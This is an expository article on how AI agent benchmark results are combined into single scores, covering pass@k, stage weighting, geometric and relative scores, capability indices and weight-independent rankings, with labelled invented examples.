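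Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) reports both for the retail tasks of the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o each solved every task at least once in 20 runs, but GPT-4.1 solved only 20% of the tasks all 20 times, and GPT-4o only 4%.

Chong and colleagues also combine pass@k with the progress rate by taking the best progress in k runs of each task and averaging over tasks. On 37 tool-use tasks with eight runs each and a simulated expert user, GPT-5 ranked fifth of six models on average progress, third on best-of-eight progress, and joint first on pass@8. GPT-5 evidently had many poor runs but usually at least one good one on each task.

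Another of their scores rewards early progress by measuring the area under the curve of progress against turns. On one task about reminders, GPT-5 and Mistral Nemo made equal progress per turn overall, but GPT-5's area was 0.61 and Mistral Nemo's was 0.88. Mistral Nemo called tools immediately, while GPT-5 first asked the user clarifying questions. Asking first may well be better when a wrong call is hard to undo, but it lowers this score.

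A win rate is the share of comparisons in which one system beats another, regardless of the margin. Claude Opus 5.5 has a higher solve rate than Claude Fable 5.1 in three of the four task families in Multi-step SWE, so its win rate against Fable is 75%, even though the two models are only two solved runs apart.

### The number of stages is a hidden weight

Equal weights make each part of a task count according to how finely the designer divided it. Suppose the designer of the invented task splits stage 4 into three, and every run that fails there fails at the first of the three. A's on-track rates become 60, 54, 50, 45, 45 and 45, and B's become 95, 90, 85, 45, 45 and 45. Both averages fall, although the agents did the same work, because the last part of the task now carries half the weight instead of a quarter.

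Splitting a stage can also change which of two models ranks higher. The table adds an invented model C, which passes the four original stages in 80, 78, 76 and 60 of 100 runs.

| Average stage completion (invented) | Four stages | Stage 4 split into three |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 52.3% | 49.8% |
| Model B | 78.8% | 67.5% |
| Model C | 73.5% | 69.0% |

Ma and colleagues found that the original subgoals in ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory, were too sparse and too unevenly weighted to reflect what a model had achieved, so they wrote new ones.

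A better method is to base the weights on what a partial result is worth. If a company has an employee who can finish stage 4 by hand, a run that passes stage 3 but fails stage 4 might be worth 60% of a complete one. The score is then 0.6S₃ + 0.4S₄, which is 48% for A and 69% for B.

Partial work can also be worth less than nothing, as when an agent cancels the old booking but fails to make the new one. Suppose a solved task is worth $100, a run that fails at stage 4 costs $30 to clean up, and other failures cost nothing. A's 100 runs are then worth 45 × $100 − 5 × $30, or $4,350. B's are worth 45 × $100 − 40 × $30, or $3,300, so B is the worse choice even though it gets further than A.

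### Reweighting Multi-step SWE

When a benchmark has several kinds of task, the number of tasks of each kind also determines its weight in the overall score. Zeng and colleagues, for instance, give version upgrades the most weight by including slightly more of them than of any other kind. The table recalculates the scores of the two leading models under other weights.

| How the tasks count | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
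|---|---|---|
| All 69 tasks equally (published) | 18.5% | 17.8% |
| Without version upgrades, 49 tasks | 22.4% | 24.5% |
| Without optimisation, 51 tasks | 12.7% | 7.8% |
| The four families equally | 18.8% | 18.2% |
| Geometric mean of the four families | 16.4% | 9.5% |

Leaving out version upgrades reverses the order, because Fable solved only 1 of its 80 upgrade runs and Opus solved 7. The data cannot establish either order, because the models are only 0.7 points apart and each published rate has a 95% interval at least 14 points wide. A team that wants to speed up a library would learn more from the optimisation results alone, where Fable has a clear lead.

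The geometric mean separates the two models most. It multiplies the four rates and takes the fourth root, so one very low rate pulls down the whole score. That suits a job that needs every ability, since excelling at optimisation doesn't make up for being unable to upgrade anything. But the score is unstable near zero. Fable succeeded in only one upgrade run. Without that success its geometric mean would be zero, and with a second it would be 11.3%. GPT-6.1 Sol is level with Fable on this measure, although it solved 28 runs and Fable solved 49.

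The choice between a geometric and an arithmetic mean matters much less when no rate is close to zero. Zhang and colleagues compare four harnesses by taking the geometric mean of each one's scores over three models. Codex CLI's scores range from 60 to 91, but its geometric mean of 73.6 is close to its arithmetic mean of 74.7. The four harnesses rank in the same order with either mean.

### Scores that depend on the other systems tested

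Benchmarks differ in difficulty, so a 10-point lead may be large on one and small on another. One remedy is to express each result as a share of the best result. Zhang and colleagues do this in a score they call Fit, which ranks harnesses for a given model:

F = (1/|B|) Σ J_b / J_b*

Here J_b is the harness's average score on benchmark b, counting any run that did not finish validly as zero. J_b* is the highest J_b of any harness tested with that model, and |B| is the number of benchmarks.

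Dividing by the best result gives each benchmark a weight of 1/J_b*, so the best result on a benchmark determines how much that benchmark counts. The next example, which is invented, compares systems X and Y on two benchmarks, first by themselves and then with a third system, Z.

| Invented | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Plain average | Relative score before Z | Relative score with Z | Win rate before Z | Win rate with Z |
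|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50 | 30 | 40 | 87.5 | 68.8 | 50% | 50% |
| Y | 40 | 40 | 40 | 90.0 | 65.0 | 50% | 25% |
| Z | 45 | 80 | 62.5 | – | 95.0 | – | 75% |

Y leads X until Z is added, and then X leads. Z's score of 80 on benchmark 2 reduces Y's advantage over X there from 25 points to 12.5, while X's advantage over Y on benchmark 1 stays at 20. Adding a third model can also change how two models rank by win rate. X and Y have equal win rates before Z is added, but X's is higher afterward because Z scores between them on benchmark 1 and above both on benchmark 2. Adding Z does not change the plain averages of X and Y.

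In the harness study, Zhang and colleagues found that leaving out any one harness changed some of the other scores but never their order. Leaving out a model or benchmark had more effect. OpenCode still came first every time, but Codex CLI overtook Pi CLI for second place without Kimi K2.7 and fell to last without LOCA-Bench. Anyone who publishes relative scores should therefore also publish the raw scores, so that readers can recalculate the relative ones when a new system appears.

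### Similar scores from different skills

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 1,800 tasks across ten purpose-built websites that record every change in their underlying state. In many tasks, the agent has to find one item, such as a bag that meets several conditions, among others that look the same until the agent opens their pages. Three small agents solved nearly the same share of the tasks.

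| Agent | Solve rate | Found the right item | Succeeded after finding it | Actions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 37.1% | 49.2% | 73.9% | 35.0 |
| Fara-7B | 35.7% | 47.3% | 75.0% | 18.9 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 34.4% | 43.3% | 78.6% | 28.3 |

The models rank in exactly the opposite order on finding the item and on finishing the task. UI-TARS's developers would probably work on its final actions, and GUI-Owl's on its search. Someone who pays per action might choose Fara, which needs about half as many actions as UI-TARS. The reversal may partly be a selection effect, because UI-TARS finds the item on more tasks and the extra ones are probably harder to finish.

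Chung and colleagues also find contrasts between stronger agents. On a question-and-answer site, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 30 points higher than one based on GPT-5.4 on moving between pages, but 6.7 points lower on opening items to inspect them. These scores measure how often an agent used a skill that appears in the reference solution, not how well it used it, so an agent that got the same information by another route would look weak at inspection.

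An overall success rate can reflect some skills much more closely than others. Among the ten web agents in *Back to Basics*, overall success had a rank correlation of 0.96 with success at choosing among fixed options, but only 0.21 with success at typing text. Qwen3.5-9B and Fara1.5-4B were 1.6 points apart overall, yet Fara1.5-4B was 8 points better at navigation and 6 points worse at choosing options.

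### Why single scores are still useful

Someone who has to choose one model to deploy needs a ranking. If the evaluator doesn't weight the results, the buyer will do so by instinct, with less information and no record of the weights. Fixing the scoring method in advance also limits selective reporting, because almost every model leads on something among dozens of stage results and failure counts, and its developer can choose to publish only that. An average over all tasks is also usually more precise than any of the results it combines.

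Abilities mostly rise together, which makes a single score less misleading than it would be if they varied independently. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models in two harnesses each on 54 benchmarks. A single common factor explained most of the variation in scores. They picked 12 benchmarks, and each of the other 42 had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with one of the 12. Three well-chosen tasks from a benchmark reproduced its ranking with an average correlation of 0.92.

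Some of this agreement comes from the choice of models, which ranged from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6. Almost any test would put those two in the same order, and rankings of closely matched models would probably agree less. Shi and colleagues also found that scores on other benchmarks were poor predictors of scores on specialised ones in finance and laboratory biology.

Rankings are also more stable than the scores behind them. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, tried to predict agents' results on eight full benchmarks from a fraction of the tasks. With the best way of choosing tasks for each benchmark, the rank correlation stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 across five tests, some of which used agents with unfamiliar harnesses or later submission dates. Even in the worst case for rankings, about 90% of pairs of agents were in the right order. But the method predicted less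 of the variation in scores, falling from 90% to as little as 54%.

The most reliable rule was to keep only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved, which removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. Choosing the hardest tasks gave the worst results, because a task that every agent fails does not help rank them. The 38 tasks in Multi-step SWE that no model solved therefore do not affect its ranking of models by solve rate.

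Ndzomga argues that rankings are also easier to defend in principle. Faulty tasks and an unrepresentative choice of tasks distort every absolute score, but a distortion that shifts or stretches all scores equally leaves their order unchanged. That is true, but many distortions in agent evaluation are unequal. Changing the harness reversed the order of MiniMax M3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview on SWE-bench-45, and a check that accepts only one method penalises models that tend to use another. When a short test puts two models in the wrong order, their scores are also likely to be close, which is where a buyer most needs help. The study predicts a benchmark's own full ranking, which may differ from the ranking on a buyer's work.

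### How capability indices merge benchmarks

A plain average over benchmarks fails when models have taken different tests, because a model tested only on hard ones looks weak. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, solves this with a method from educational testing called item response theory. It assumes that

expected score of model m on benchmark b = 1/(1 + exp(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

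where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how steeply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. A computer finds the values that best fit all the published scores at once. The resulting capability scale has no natural zero or unit, so these are fixed by convention.

When α_b is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A model two units above should score 88%, and one four units above 98%. A benchmark on which every model scores close to 0% or 100% therefore provides little information about their relative capability. Two models can be compared without having taken any of the same benchmarks, as long as results from other models link the benchmarks.

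The method calculates the weights instead of leaving them to judgement, but the calculation measures how closely a benchmark's results agree with the others, not how important the benchmark is. A benchmark that tests an unusual skill gets a flatter curve and less influence on the index than one whose results follow the common pattern, even if a particular company needs exactly that skill.

### A general index and routine office work

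*Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) tested how well such an index predicts performance on everyday work. The study's benchmark, KAMI, has 19 types of question about files, text, spreadsheets and databases, and most models answered 4,560 randomised versions of them. Roig compared the results with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time combined ten benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, programming and tool use.

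The index identified the best and worst models but misranked some of the others. Claude 3.5 Haiku was second from last on the index but answered 75.8% of KAMI's questions correctly, the second-highest score. Llama 3.1 70B was also near the bottom of the index but scored 73.4% on KAMI. Roig concludes that the index is not a useful guide to routine office work.

The published figures support a milder conclusion, that the index predicted KAMI rankings fairly well for most of the models but very badly for two. Across the 24 models with both scores, the rank correlation between the index and KAMI is about 0.56. Without Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B, which cause most of the disagreement, it is about 0.86. Haiku's index score was only an estimate. A buyer could not have known in advance that these two models would be the exceptions.

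The combined index also matched the KAMI ranking much more closely than a single benchmark did. Roig's tables include τ²-bench telecom scores for 18 of these models. For those 18, the rank correlation with KAMI is about 0.06 for τ²-bench alone and 0.58 for the index.

KAMI's total score also gives some skills more weight than others. Its easiest database question appears four times among the 19 types, three of them with a different answer format, so one simple skill makes up about a fifth of the score. The best model overall did worse than Llama 4 Scout on a question about finding two words in a text file, succeeding 58% of the time compared with 80%. Roig works for Kamiwaza, the company that developed KAMI, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so it would be worth repeating the comparison with current models and an independent set of office tasks.

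### Orders that hold under any weights

Some comparisons need no weights at all. If one model does at least as well as another at every stage, it scores at least as high under any non-negative weights, because the difference between them,

Σₖ wₖ(Sₖ of B − Sₖ of A),

is then a sum of terms that are all zero or positive. B's on-track rates are at least as high as A's at all four stages, so B ranks at least as high as A however the evaluator weights them. The $30 cost of a failure at stage 4 could put A ahead only because it amounts to a negative weight on stage 3.

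Whether one model dominates in this way depends on which rate the evaluator uses. B's conditional pass rate is higher than A's at the first three stages but lower at stage 4 (53% against 90%), so neither model dominates on that measure. Dividing the task into finer stages can also remove the dominance. If B's 40 failures at stage 4 all happen in the first half of the stage and A's 5 all happen in the second half, a checkpoint in the middle would put A ahead, 50 to 45.

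The same test works for task families. The nine models in Multi-step SWE form 36 pairs, and in 29 of them one model does at least as well as the other in all four families, so no choice of family weights could reverse their order. For example, Fable 5.1 is the only model that outscores Opus 5.5 in any family. The order within the other seven pairs depends on the weights. Four of these pairs include Fable, because it is so strong at optimisation and so weak at version upgrades.

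These counts use the observed rates, and some families have as few as 13 tasks, so more runs would probably change some of the counts. To claim that one model is truly better at every stage, an evaluator has to test each stage separately and find a significant lead in every test. This claim needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because a single false positive isn't enough to establish it.

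For the remaining pairs, the evaluator can report the weight at which the order changes. If one model leads by d points on the average of all the other stages, and its rival leads by g points on the stage in question, the first model ranks higher as long as that stage has a weight below

d/(d + g)

In the invented example, model B leads model C by 12 points on the average of the first three stages, and C leads by 15 on the last. B therefore ranks higher if the last stage has less than 44% of the weight. A buyer who considers unfinished work nearly worthless can choose C without settling on an exact weight.

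The ranking of Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 depends on the weight given to optimisation. Opus leads by 4.9 points on the other 51 tasks and Fable leads by 11.1 points on optimisation, so Fable would overtake Opus if the weight of optimisation rose from its current 26% to above about 31%. A leaderboard could print this threshold beside the two scores, with an interval from resampling the tasks, and list the results for each task family underneath so that readers can apply their own weights.
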